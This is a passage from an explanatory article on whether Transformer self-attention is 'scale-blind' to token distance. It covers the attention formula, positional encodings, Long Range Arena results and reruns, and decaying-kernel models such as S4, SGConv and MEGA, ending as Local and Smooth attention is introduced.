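# Scale-blindness in self-attention and performance on long-range sequence tasks

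## How self-attention treats distance, and what "scale-blind" means

A Transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a text, the pixels of an image taken row by row, or the symbols of a formula. Most large language models are Transformers. Self-attention is the operation that moves information from one place in the sequence to another. In its standard form, it compares two neighbouring elements in the same way as two elements thousands of places apart. In April 2026, Giansalvo Cirrincione, a researcher at the Université de Picardie Jules Verne in Amiens, called this property "scale-blind" and argued that it causes weak results on tasks that need short and long ranges at once. Whether he is right depends largely on what self-attention computes.

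### The attention formula

A Transformer works on tokens, which are the units of its input (a word, part of a word, a character, a pixel), and it represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture. For each token $i$ the network multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, scaled down:

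$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. (The division keeps scores from growing with the size of the vectors. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from.)

The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token $i$ is then the average of all the values under those weights:

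$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Papers usually stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and write the whole thing as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A Transformer runs several copies of this operation, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads. After each attention step, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Attention is therefore the only place where tokens interact (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*).

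### Why order makes no difference

In the formula for the score, $i$ and $j$ are only labels. Nothing in it measures how far apart the two tokens stand.

Suppose that in a sequence of three tokens, A, B and C, A's query scores 2 against B's key and 0 against C's key and A's own key. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are $7.39/9.39 \approx 0.79$ for B and $1/9.39 \approx 0.11$ for each of the others, and the output for A is $0.79\,v_B + 0.11\,v_A + 0.11\,v_C$. Reordering the tokens as A, C, B puts B two places from A instead of one, but changes no query, key or value, so each token keeps its score and the output for A stays the same. In a sequence of 5,000 tokens, swapping B with the last token would also leave the output for A unchanged.

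In general, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders the rows of the input $X$, then

$$\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{Attn}(X)$$

which is how Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey of the subject, writes it. Shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and does nothing else. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of a text with its tokens reversed: the layer produces the old output, reversed, even though the reversed text is probably nonsense.

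Stacking self-attention layers preserves this property. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, gives a short proof by induction. Reordering the input reorders the score matrix. The softmax works on each row separately, so it preserves the reordering, and the next layer receives the same vectors in a new order. The same argument then applies to that layer. Such a network therefore cannot solve any task in which word order changes the answer. For example, a classifier of this kind has to give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same label. *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (2022) states that any two tokens in attention are at distance 1, and that without position information the model is a bag of words.

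The one exception is the causal mask used in language models that generate text. It sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each token takes information only from itself and the tokens before it. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is sensitive to order. Cirrincione's theorem is stated for any Transformer without a positional signal, so it must be restricted to unmasked attention, unless the mask is counted as a positional signal.

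However, the mask supplies only order, not distance. Within a single layer, the last token still averages over its predecessors as an unordered set. Wu and colleagues found that with a causal mask, no positional encoding and bounded weights, the first token's share in the context of every other token tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. This positional bias favours early tokens, which are far from most positions in a long sequence.

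### Inductive bias, and the contrast with convolution

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer one solution over another before it has any data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) write in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that a bias usually makes a system less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, and that a bias that does not match the problem can make results worse.

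Convolution is the standard example of a strong one. A convolution of width 3 computes each output from a token and its two neighbours,

$$y_i = w_{-1}x_{i-1} + w_0 x_i + w_1 x_{i+1}$$

with the same three weights at every position. A token two places away contributes nothing in that layer. Information from further off has to arrive through a stack of layers, so the network combines neighbours first and distant elements later, whatever the training data look like. Battaglia and colleagues list locality as the bias of a convolutional layer. They describe the bias of a fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output, as weak.

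Self-attention has a relatively weak inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) classifies attention layers by the connections each design assumes. Standard self-attention assumes that every token connects to every other, because the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. Masked attention assumes an ordering. Only strided attention, which connects each token to a fixed number of its predecessors, has locality similar to that of a convolution.

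Vaswani and colleagues saw it as a strength that attention allows "modeling of dependencies without regard to their distance". To support this, they counted the steps a signal needs to get from one position to another. In a recurrent network, which handles tokens one after another, the number grows in proportion to the sequence length $n$. A stack of ordinary convolutions of width $k$ needs about $n/k$ layers, or about $\log_k n$ if the convolutions skip positions at growing intervals. Attention needs one step for any pair, and they reasoned that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. They acknowledged that averaging over many positions blurs the result, and they added multiple heads partly to counteract that.

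A state space model (SSM), another kind of network used for long sequences, processes tokens in order. It updates a hidden state by a linear rule, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, then computes the output $y_t = C h_t$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every step, as in the SSM known as S4, the computation is one long convolution in which the token $k$ steps back has the weight $C A^k B$, so the weight is a function of distance by construction.

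### Positional encodings

When word order matters, unmasked attention needs a positional encoding, which supplies information about where tokens are in the sequence. Transformers normally include one, and four kinds are relevant here.

- Learned encodings add a trained vector for each position to the token's vector, from a table that ends at some maximum length: $x_i' = x_i + p_i$.
- Sinusoidal encodings, the choice of Vaswani and colleagues, add a fixed vector of sines and cosines whose wavelengths run from about 6 positions to about 63,000: $p_{i,2r} = \sin(i/10000^{2r/d})$ and $p_{i,2r+1} = \cos(i/10000^{2r/d})$, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $r$ numbers the pairs.
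- Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that only the offset between the two tokens remains in the score: $s_{ij} = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. The matrix $R_{j-i}$ rotates the $r$-th pair of coordinates by the angle $(j-i)\,\theta_r$, with $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d_k}$ in the classic version.
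- Linear-bias encoding (ALiBi), from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} - m_h\,\lvert i-j\rvert$. Each head $h$ has its own fixed slope $m_h$, and in a model with eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256.

According to Li, GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned encodings, BLOOM uses ALiBi, and most open models since 2022, including Llama and Qwen, use some version of rotary encoding.

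All four put an end to the order-independence of the three-token example. They do not all add a preference for nearby tokens, and the formulas show why. With an added position vector, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i + p_i)\,M\,(x_j + p_j)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where the vectors are rows and $M$ is the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Multiplied out, this has four terms, and only one of them, $p_i M p_j^\top$, compares the two positions with no content mixed in. Since $M$ is learned, the formula leaves it open whether near pairs or distant pairs score higher. Sinusoidal vectors come closer to a built-in measure of distance, because the plain dot product $p_i \cdot p_j$ depends only on $i-j$. But the network does not use the plain dot product, as Li notes. It has to learn an $M$ that takes advantage of the pattern.

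ALiBi, by contrast, has a built-in penalty for distance. In the three-token example, with a slope of 1/2, B scores $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ when it is next to A and $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ when it is five places away. Press and colleagues state that their method has an inductive bias towards recency.

### The claim

The term "scale-blind" comes from *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer*, in which Cirrincione (2026) writes that standard self-attention treats every pair of tokens "with equal architectural capacity", whether they are adjacent or half a sequence apart. The network must therefore learn to ignore distant tokens where local context is enough, and to use the whole sequence where the task requires it, "with no structural prior to guide either regime". The paper's evidence comes from the Long Range Arena (LRA), a 2020 benchmark of six classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements.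 On the ListOps task, which consists of nested operations on digits, standard attention reached 36.37% at a length of 2,048. Cirrincione proposes computing attention on compressed copies of the sequence as well as on the sequence itself.

"Scale" here means the distance, in tokens, over which a dependency runs. An architecture is scale-blind if nothing built into it treats near and distant tokens differently. A trained Transformer may well contain heads that put nearly all their weight on the previous token, but the term describes the architecture, which is still scale-blind.

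The "single-scale bias" that the paper also describes is not quite the same problem as having no preference about distance, though the paper treats them as the same. A model with ALiBi has a distance preference but still compares only single tokens, at one resolution. A model that also attends to compressed blocks works at several resolutions but could still have no preference between nearby and distant blocks. Adding a distance penalty would address the missing preference but not the single resolution.

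Both complaints are separate from the better-known problem with long sequences, which is the amount of computation attention requires. A sequence of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ scores per head, or a million for 1,000 tokens and 256 million for 16,000. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, call this the problem of efficiency and distinguish it from effectiveness, the model's ability to use a long context. Faster computers would not fix scale-blindness, and Cirrincione's method takes up to 4/3 as many operations to compute its scores as standard attention does.

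Cirrincione goes further, claiming that efficient variants of attention leave the structural bias unchanged. This is true of methods like Performer, which approximates the softmax over all pairs of tokens, but not of Longformer, which saves computation by restricting most tokens to a window of neighbours. The window is also a locality bias, much like the strided attention that Mijangos and colleagues analyse.

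The charge of scale-blindness is really three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Standard self-attention has no structural prior over distance.
2. The lack of such a prior hurts performance on tasks that mix short and long ranges.
3. The results on the Long Range Arena show this harm.

The claim about the missing prior is mathematical. It is true for unmasked attention without position information, by the order-independence argument, and false for attention with ALiBi. For learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings, it depends on whether information about distance counts as a prior when the network still has to learn how to use it. Cirrincione makes the claim without mentioning positional encodings, which is odd given that the same author's paper on them came out in the same month.

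The claim that a missing prior hurts performance is empirical and does not follow from the mathematics. A network with no built-in preference can learn one from data, and if Battaglia and colleagues are right about the trade-off between priors and data, the lack of a prior should hurt most when examples are few. Zimerman and Wolf see no reason why gradients should vanish more over long distances than over short ones, because attention processes every pair of positions in the same way. Uniform treatment helps in that respect, but they still conclude that Transformers do badly on long-range tasks because they lack a suitable inductive bias and overfit.

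A Transformer could score 36.37% on the benchmark because it lacks a preference for nearby tokens, because it works at a single resolution, or because it was inadequately trained, so the score alone doesn't establish the cause. And if the benchmark mostly rewards short-range patterns, a low score is weak evidence of how well the model combines information across ranges.

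## What the Long Range Arena tests and how Transformers scored

The 36.37% that Cirrincione quotes for ListOps matches the score in *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark. By 2020 researchers had proposed many "efficient" Transformers, which save computation by skipping or approximating some of the $n^2$ scores, but in most papers they tested their own model on data they had chosen themselves. Tay and colleagues wanted a common set of tasks for comparing these models, not a test of whether attention handles distance well. They kept the tasks light enough for researchers without large computers. They also ruled out pretraining (training a model on other data first), because earlier papers had mixed up its benefits with those of the architecture.

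### The six tasks

In every task the model reads a sequence and picks one label.

| Task | Input | Length in tokens | Classes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | up to 2,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Text | A film review, byte by byte | up to 4,000 | 2 | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, byte by byte | up to 4,000 each | 2 | 50% |
| Image | A 32×32 greyscale picture, pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 10 | 10% |
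| Pathfinder | A 32×32 drawing of dashed lines | 1,024 | 2 | 50% |
| Path-X | The same kind of drawing at 128×128 | 16,384 | 2 | 50% |

In the Text task, a model classifies reviews from the film site IMDb as positive or negative. The model reads single characters instead of words, which makes the sequences longer and the task harder. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining reach the high 80s on the word version and only the mid 60s on the character version. The lengths in the table are maximums. According to the appendix of *Long-Short Transformer* (2021), the average review has 1,296 characters and the average ListOps expression has 888 tokens.

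In the Retrieval task, the model must decide whether two papers have a citation link. It turns each paper into one vector, and a small classifier then compares the vectors. Tay and colleagues describe the input as 8,000 tokens long, but they deliberately block attention between the two papers, so no attention weight spans more than 4,000 tokens.

The Image task uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. The model receives each of the 256 brightness levels as a separate symbol, with no indication that level 100 is close to level 101. It receives the pixels row by row, so a pixel's right-hand neighbour is one position away in the sequence, but the pixel below it is 32 positions away.

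In Pathfinder, the model sees an image of two small circles among dashed lines, some of them distractors, and must decide whether a line connects the circles. The training set has 160,000 images, according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of sequence models. Path-X is the same puzzle on a larger grid, where each pixel is 128 positions in the sequence from the pixel directly below it. Tay and colleagues included it to see whether a model that can solve the puzzle at 1,024 tokens fails at 16,000.

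### One ListOps expression, step by step

ListOps is the task that most plainly mixes short and long ranges. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, designed the original, shorter version to test whether a network can learn to parse, that is, to work out which elements belong together. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and the last digit of a sum. (Tay and colleagues list the mean in place of the minimum, but their own example uses the minimum.) With an opening bracket and its operator counted as one token, that example has 17 tokens:

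```
token:    [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3 ] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1  5  8  9  2  ]  ]
position: 1    2 3 4    5 6 7 8 9 10      11 12 13 14 15 16 17
```

The inner lists have to come first.

1. The minimum of 2 and 3 is 2. Everything this step needs lies between positions 4 and 7.
2. The median of 1, 5, 8, 9 and 2 is the middle value of 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, which is 5. This step needs positions 10 to 16.
3. The outer list is now 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 5, and its maximum is 5. The operator is at position 1 and the list that supplies the winning value ends at position 16.

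The first two steps are local, and the third spans the whole expression. In an expression of 2,000 tokens, the innermost lists can be as short as they are here, while the outermost operator may be nearly 2,000 tokens from its last argument. That one operator can also change the answer, which would be 0 in this example if position 1 held a minimum instead of a maximum.

A preference for nearby tokens would help with the first two steps, but a model also has to keep track of the brackets to determine which operator a digit belongs to. The digit 1 at position 8 is four places after the minimum operator and seven after the maximum, yet it belongs to the maximum because the bracket at position 7 has closed the minimum operator's list. The 0 at position 9 is right next to the median operator but does not belong to it.

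Nangia and Bowman explain that this is hard for a network that reads from left to right because the operator comes first. The network must keep track of every operation that is still open, and their number grows with the depth of nesting. On their version, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) reached at most 74.4%. A TreeLSTM, which receives the correct grouping along with the expression, reached 98.7%, so the arithmetic is evidently not the obstacle. *Ordered Memory* (2019) later reached 99.9% with a network that learns the grouping by itself.

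But a model can score above 10% on ListOps without parsing the expression. The largest of ten random digits is a 9 about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$), so a model that reads only the outermost operator and guesses 9 for a maximum and 0 for a minimum does better than chance.

### How far attention has to reach

Tay and colleagues tried to measure how much distance each task demands. They took their best vanilla Transformer for the task and computed the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

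$$\text{span} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\lvert i-j\rvert$$

They averaged this over all attention modules and 1,000 validation examples, and called the result the "required attention span". It was high for all the tasks they measured, and they concluded that a Transformer must do more than combine local information.

A model that spreads its attention evenly over a sequence of $n$ tokens has a required attention span of about $n/3$, or 341 for 1,024 tokens, whatever the task is. A high span may therefore mean that the task needs distant tokens, or only that the model never learned to ignore them, as we would expect if self-attention is scale-blind. Tay and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that a better model might need only shorter ranges. Doubts about what the tasks measure have grown since, and *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*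 (2025) calls for a redesign of the benchmark.

### The 2020 scores

Tay and colleagues compared the vanilla Transformer with ten efficient variants. The main ones scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | How it saves computation | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Transformer | It doesn't | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
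| BigBird | Window of neighbours, plus random and global links | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Longformer | Window of neighbours, plus a few global tokens | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Performer | Approximates the softmax | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Linformer | Compresses the keys and values | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
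| Reformer | Compares only tokens in the same hash bucket | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Linear Transformer | Replaces the softmax with a cheaper function | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | Cuts the sequence into separate blocks | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

On Path-X every model stayed at chance, whether Tay and colleagues trained it on Path-X directly or trained it on Pathfinder and then tested it on the larger images. They left the task out of the average because it made no difference to the ranking. Other papers count it as 50%, which is why two averages are in circulation for the same Transformer:

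$$\frac{36.37+64.27+57.46+42.44+71.40}{5} = 54.39 \qquad \frac{271.94+50}{6} = 53.66$$

The second figure appears in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), the paper that introduced S4. It is the right one to compare with the later averages of 86 to 88 from models that solve Path-X, such as S4 and MEGA (which adds a moving average to attention).

The raw percentages are easy to misread because chance accuracy differs between tasks. Guessing would average 34% over the five tasks, so the vanilla Transformer was about 20 points better than guessing. It scored higher on Retrieval (57.46%) than on ListOps (36.37%), but its Retrieval score is only 7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while its ListOps score is 26 points above chance.

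### What the comparison can't isolate

A test of whether the lack of a distance preference hurts performance would need two models that differ only in how they treat distance. The 2020 table has no such pair, because Tay and colleagues chose the models for their computational efficiency. Each variant changes which pairs of tokens interact or how accurately the model computes their scores, and often both. In their speed and memory tests at 4,000 tokens, Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the vanilla Transformer and used about a ninth of the memory.

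Longformer comes closest, since its window is a locality bias. It scored slightly below the vanilla Transformer on all five tasks, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a preference for nearby tokens would help, because the window also removes most of the distant pairs, and the table has no error bars, without which differences this small mean little.

Local attention's score of 15.82% on ListOps probably reflects a detail of the set-up, so it is weaker evidence that purely local processing fails than it appears. Tay and colleagues used blocks that do not overlap, and on the three text-based tasks the classifier takes its input from one special token. If that token can attend only to its own block, information from most of the sequence cannot reach the classifier, however many layers the network has. Local attention scored close to chance on those three tasks,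 but on Image it was within a point of the vanilla Transformer. Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, let neighbouring blocks overlap and added one global token, which exchanges information with every other token. Local attention then scored 37.4% on ListOps, as good as full attention.

Two experiments on the Image task, in the appendix of the 2020 paper, relate more directly to distance. In the first, Tay and colleagues used a 3×3 convolution in place of the layer that turns each pixel into a vector, and the vanilla Transformer's score rose from 42.44% to 75.32%. In the second, they gave the Transformer positional encodings based on the offset between two pixels in the picture, and it scored 61.72%. They excluded both results from the benchmark because models were meant to do the task without such help.

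The 33-point gain from the convolution is hard to attribute to locality alone, because a convolution on pixel values also treats brightness levels as ordered numbers, which Tay and colleagues had found their models struggled to learn. The second experiment tests locality more cleanly. It supplies information about two-dimensional distance without fixing how the model uses it, and this produced a 19-point gain.

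The baseline for Image also had position information, in the form of learned positional encodings. After training, pixels close together in the picture had more similar position vectors than pixels far apart, so the model had learned something about distance. But it scored only 42.44% on the test images, compared with 89.21% for an ordinary convolutional network. It had also overfitted, reaching 69.45% on the training images.

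### An unstable baseline

Tay and colleagues fixed the number of layers, heads and dimensions for all models on a given task, and warned that tuning might change both the scores and their order. In the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Long Range Arena for Benchmarking Efficient Transformers* copies, they add that they did not prioritise searching for better settings. Several groups have since trained the vanilla Transformer on the tasks again:

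| Source | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues (2020) | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 |
| *Nyströmformer* (2021) | 37.10 | 65.02 | 79.35 | 38.20 | 74.16 |
| *Long-Short Transformer* (2021) | 37.1 | 65.4 | 82.3 | – | – |
| Zeng and colleagues (2022) | 37.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 | 38.5 | 72.8 |
| Puri and colleagues (2026) | 36.70 | 64.93 | 77.18 | 38.02 | 70.52 |

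*Nyströmformer* (2021) proposed another approximation of attention and reran the standard version for comparison. Zeng, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Multi Resolution Analysis (MRA) for Approximate Self-Attention*, and Puri, Joglekar and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, also reran standard attention to compare it with their own methods. The reruns are not fully independent, because Zeng and colleagues reused the code and settings of *Nyströmformer*, and *Long-Short Transformer* reused most of the same settings.

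Retrieval accuracy rose from 57% to between 77% and 82% with no change to the attention formula. This gain alone adds at least four points to the five-task average, more than the gap in 2020 between the vanilla Transformer and any variant except local attention.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the rise to longer training. They call the original limit on training steps arbitrary and say that various papers improved hugely on this task just by training for more steps. *Long-Short Transformer* is consistent with this, since it used 30,000 steps where Tay and colleagues used 5,000. It also reports that a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, improved every model. Other differences could also explain the rise. The model in *Nyströmformer* is smaller than the original and averages over all tokens instead of reading one special token, and the paper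 reports higher Retrieval scores for every model even with the original hyperparameters. Zeng and colleagues did not use the official code because of a consistency problem. Nobody seems to have tested these changes separately, so longer training is the most likely cause but not an established one.

The old figure has nevertheless stayed in use. The S4 paper prints the 2020 score of 57.46% for standard attention on Retrieval a few lines above 79.56% for Nyströmformer. The two models differ by 0.2 points in *Nyströmformer*, which ran both under the same conditions, but the S4 paper's figures make the approximation look 22 points better than standard attention.

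On ListOps, by contrast, the vanilla Transformer has scored between 36.4% and 37.1% in every rerun, so the number Cirrincione relies on is at least reproducible. The variants' scores have changed more. In 2020 they fell into two groups, one between 33% and 38% and the other between 15% and 19%. Tay and colleagues suggested that methods in the lower group, such as Performer, might be poorly suited to hierarchical data, but Zeng and colleagues later measured Performer at 36.7%. Reformer fell from 37.27% in 2020 to 18.9% in their runs, although Xiong and colleagues had already got 37.9% with its hashing method. One model in Zeng and colleagues' table averages 24.7% with an error bar of 17.5 points, as one would expect if only some of its training runs got stuck at low scores.

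Xiong and colleagues carefully tuned their eight variants, and all scored between 37.1% and 37.9% on ListOps. Some of these models attend mainly to a window of neighbouring tokens, some select tokens by content, and some approximate attention over the whole sequence. The windowed models did not score meaningfully higher than the vanilla Transformer, which suggests that its 37% is not due to the lack of a locality bias. Higher scores are possible on the task, since S4 reaches 59.60%, and Transformers also score far higher after self-pretraining, in which they first learn to predict the tokens of the task's own training data.

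## The view that attention needs a built-in preference for nearby tokens

S4 weights tokens by distance and beats the vanilla Transformer by about 22 points on ListOps. The simplest guess is that attention does badly because it lacks this weighting. Zimerman and Wolf (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, the published version of their 2023 preprint. They argue that Transformers fail on the benchmark because they generalise badly, then look for a bias that the successful models share and build it into attention.

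### Why they blame generalisation

A network can fail because no setting of its weights solves the task, because training doesn't find the right setting, or because training finds one that fits the training examples but does poorly on new ones. Zimerman and Wolf try to rule out the first two explanations.

Large Transformers with positional encodings reached close to 100% accuracy when they were trained on the benchmark's data, including the validation examples. This shows that they have enough capacity to store the answers, but a large network can memorise answers without representing any general rule.

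They also prove that one attention head can compute any one channel of an SSM layer (the part that handles a single entry of the token vectors). In the proof, each position has a unique positional encoding, and the head's scores don't depend on content. The score for a token $k$ steps back is the logarithm of the SSM's weight for that distance. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which recovers the SSM's weights. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so an extra empty token takes the remaining weight.

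The theorem makes strong assumptions. The token vectors need one more entry than the sequence has tokens, or 16,385 for Path-X, while Zimerman and Wolf's own models use 64 or 256. The logarithm also requires positive weights, so a kernel with both positive and negative weights would need at least two heads, one subtracted from the other. The theorem therefore shows that attention can represent the SSM's solution in principle, but leaves open whether a Transformer of ordinary width can.

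They argue from the transformer's design that optimisation isn't the problem. Attention treats near and distant pairs of tokens equally, and the number of nonlinear steps between two tokens doesn't grow with distance, whereas in an ordinary recurrent network it does. Transformers also have normalisation layers and residual connections, which keep training stable. These features are reasons to expect training to work, but they don't show that it did. The jump in Retrieval accuracy in the reruns suggests that some of the 2020 models hadn't finished learning.

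Zimerman and Wolf offer two observations to support the remaining explanation, generalisation. The best models on the benchmark have strong built-in biases, and Zimerman and Wolf's modified Transformer improved a lot with more training data, while other Transformers improved less. The second observation does not fit the argument well, because if a good bias substitutes for data, the ordinary Transformer should gain most from extra examples.

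*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* provides better evidence. It describes SSMs trained on CIFAR-10 images, pixel by pixel, from several starting values. All of them reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their validation accuracies differed by more than 15 points, so they differed in how well they generalised. The vanilla Transformer of 2020 overfitted on the Image task, but it also fitted the training images poorly, reaching only 69% accuracy on them.

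### How a recurrence turns into a decaying kernel

To find out what bias might help, Zimerman and Wolf looked at models that do well on the benchmark, chiefly S4, SGConv and MEGA. All three use a decaying kernel, a set of convolution weights that shrink as distance grows.

In S4 the decay comes from the recurrence $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. Starting from an empty state, the first three steps are

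$$h_0 = Bx_0, \qquad h_1 = ABx_0 + Bx_1, \qquad h_2 = A^2Bx_0 + ABx_1 + Bx_2$$

and the output at the third step is therefore

$$y_2 = CA^2B\,x_0 + CAB\,x_1 + CB\,x_2$$

Each step back in the sequence adds one more factor of $A$. If $A$ were 0.9, and $B$ and $C$ were 1, the current token would have weight 1, the previous one 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and a token 100 steps back about 0.00003. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* that the powers of a matrix $A$ also shrink exponentially if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

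A kernel that decays can still give weight to distant tokens. With a decay factor of 0.999 per step instead of 0.9, a token 1,000 steps back keeps a weight of 0.37. S4's $A$ is a matrix, so its kernel can combine fast and slow rates. Training starts with $A$ set to HiPPO values, which make the state a good summary of the whole history. The S4 researchers plotted the kernels of a model trained on Path-X and found that those in the first layer covered a few rows of the image, while those in the last layer spanned all 16,384 positions.

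Li and colleagues looked for the necessary parts of S4's complicated design and settled on two principles: the number of parameters should grow slowly with sequence length, and the weights should shrink with distance. They built a convolution, SGConv, directly from these principles. SGConv joins pieces of kernel end to end. Every piece has the same number of parameters, but later pieces are stretched to cover more positions, and each has half the weight of the one before. For 1,024 tokens and 32 parameters per piece, the six pieces cover 32, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 positions. That takes 192 parameters, where an unrestricted kernel would need 1,024.

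To test the second principle, they multiplied the kernel by $1/p^t$, where $p$ is the position in the kernel, and varied $t$ from 0 (no decay) to 2 on the Text task. They concluded that decay was crucial for good accuracy. This tests a distance preference fairly directly, but only in a convolution and on one task.

Zimerman and Wolf describe the shared pattern as exponential decay, but SGConv's decay is slower than that. Its weight halves each time the distance roughly doubles, so it falls roughly in proportion to 1/distance, and the last piece in the example still has 1/32 of the first one's weight. An exponential kernel with a rate of 0.9 is almost zero at that range. SGConv also stretches the later pieces, so it represents distant tokens more coarsely than near ones. Its success is therefore as much evidence for using several resolutions as for preferring nearby tokens.

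MEGA is the closest of the three to a Transformer. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Mega*, call attention "position-agnostic" and add an exponential moving average before it:

$$y_t = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,y_{t-1}$$

where $a$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A token $k$ steps back has the weight $a(1-a)^k$. MEGA uses a more flexible version, with several averages for each entry of the token vectors. It computes queries and keys from the averaged tokens and values from the original ones, so each score compares two neighbourhoods instead of two single tokens.

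The three models score as follows on the benchmark, in per cent:

| Task | S4, first version | S4, later version | SGConv | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.35 | 59.60 | 61.45 | 63.14 |
| Text | 76.02 | 86.82 | 89.20 | 90.43 |
| Retrieval | 87.09 | 90.90 | 91.11 | 91.25 |
| Image | 87.26 | 88.65 | 87.97 | 90.44 |
| Pathfinder | 86.05 | 94.20 | 95.46 | 96.01 |
| Path-X | 88.10 | 96.35 | 97.83 | 97.98 |
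| Average | 80.48 | 86.09 | 87.17 | 88.21 |

The two versions of S4 suggest that the kernel does not explain all of the model's performance. According to Ma and colleagues, the later version used larger models and better-tuned settings, and Zimerman and Wolf add that it reads the sequence in both directions. Together these changes raised the score by more than five points.

Ma and colleagues also removed the moving average from MEGA. Accuracy on Text and Image dropped sharply, and even the simplest version of the average recovered much of the loss. This is stronger evidence for the view than the overall scores, because the two models differ in only one component. But the average both favours recent tokens and blends neighbouring tokens before attention compares them, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

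In an appendix, Zimerman and Wolf list twelve successful kinds of layer, all with a decaying structure. They chose layers that had scored above 85% on the benchmark or set records on other long-range tests, so the list can't show how many layers with decaying kernels fail. It also doesn't show that decay is necessary, since *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* reports that unrestricted convolutions do equally well with better training.

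### Local and Smooth attention

Zimerman and Wolf then brought two features of these kernels, decay and smoothness, into a Transformer. Their Local and Smooth (LaS) attention changes the standard formula in two places:

$$\text{LaS}_h(Q,K,V) = \text{pool}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(e^{-\alpha_h D} \odot \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right)V$$

$D$ is the table of distances between tokens, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The first change multiplies each score by $e^{-\alpha_h D}$, a factor that shrinks with distance. Each head $h$ has its own fixed $\alpha_h$, so different heads can attend over different ranges, and one head has $\alpha_h = 0$, which leaves its scores unchanged. The second change, pooling, replaces each attention weight with the average over a window of three or five tokens around it. Neither change adds learned parameters. The models use a causal mask.

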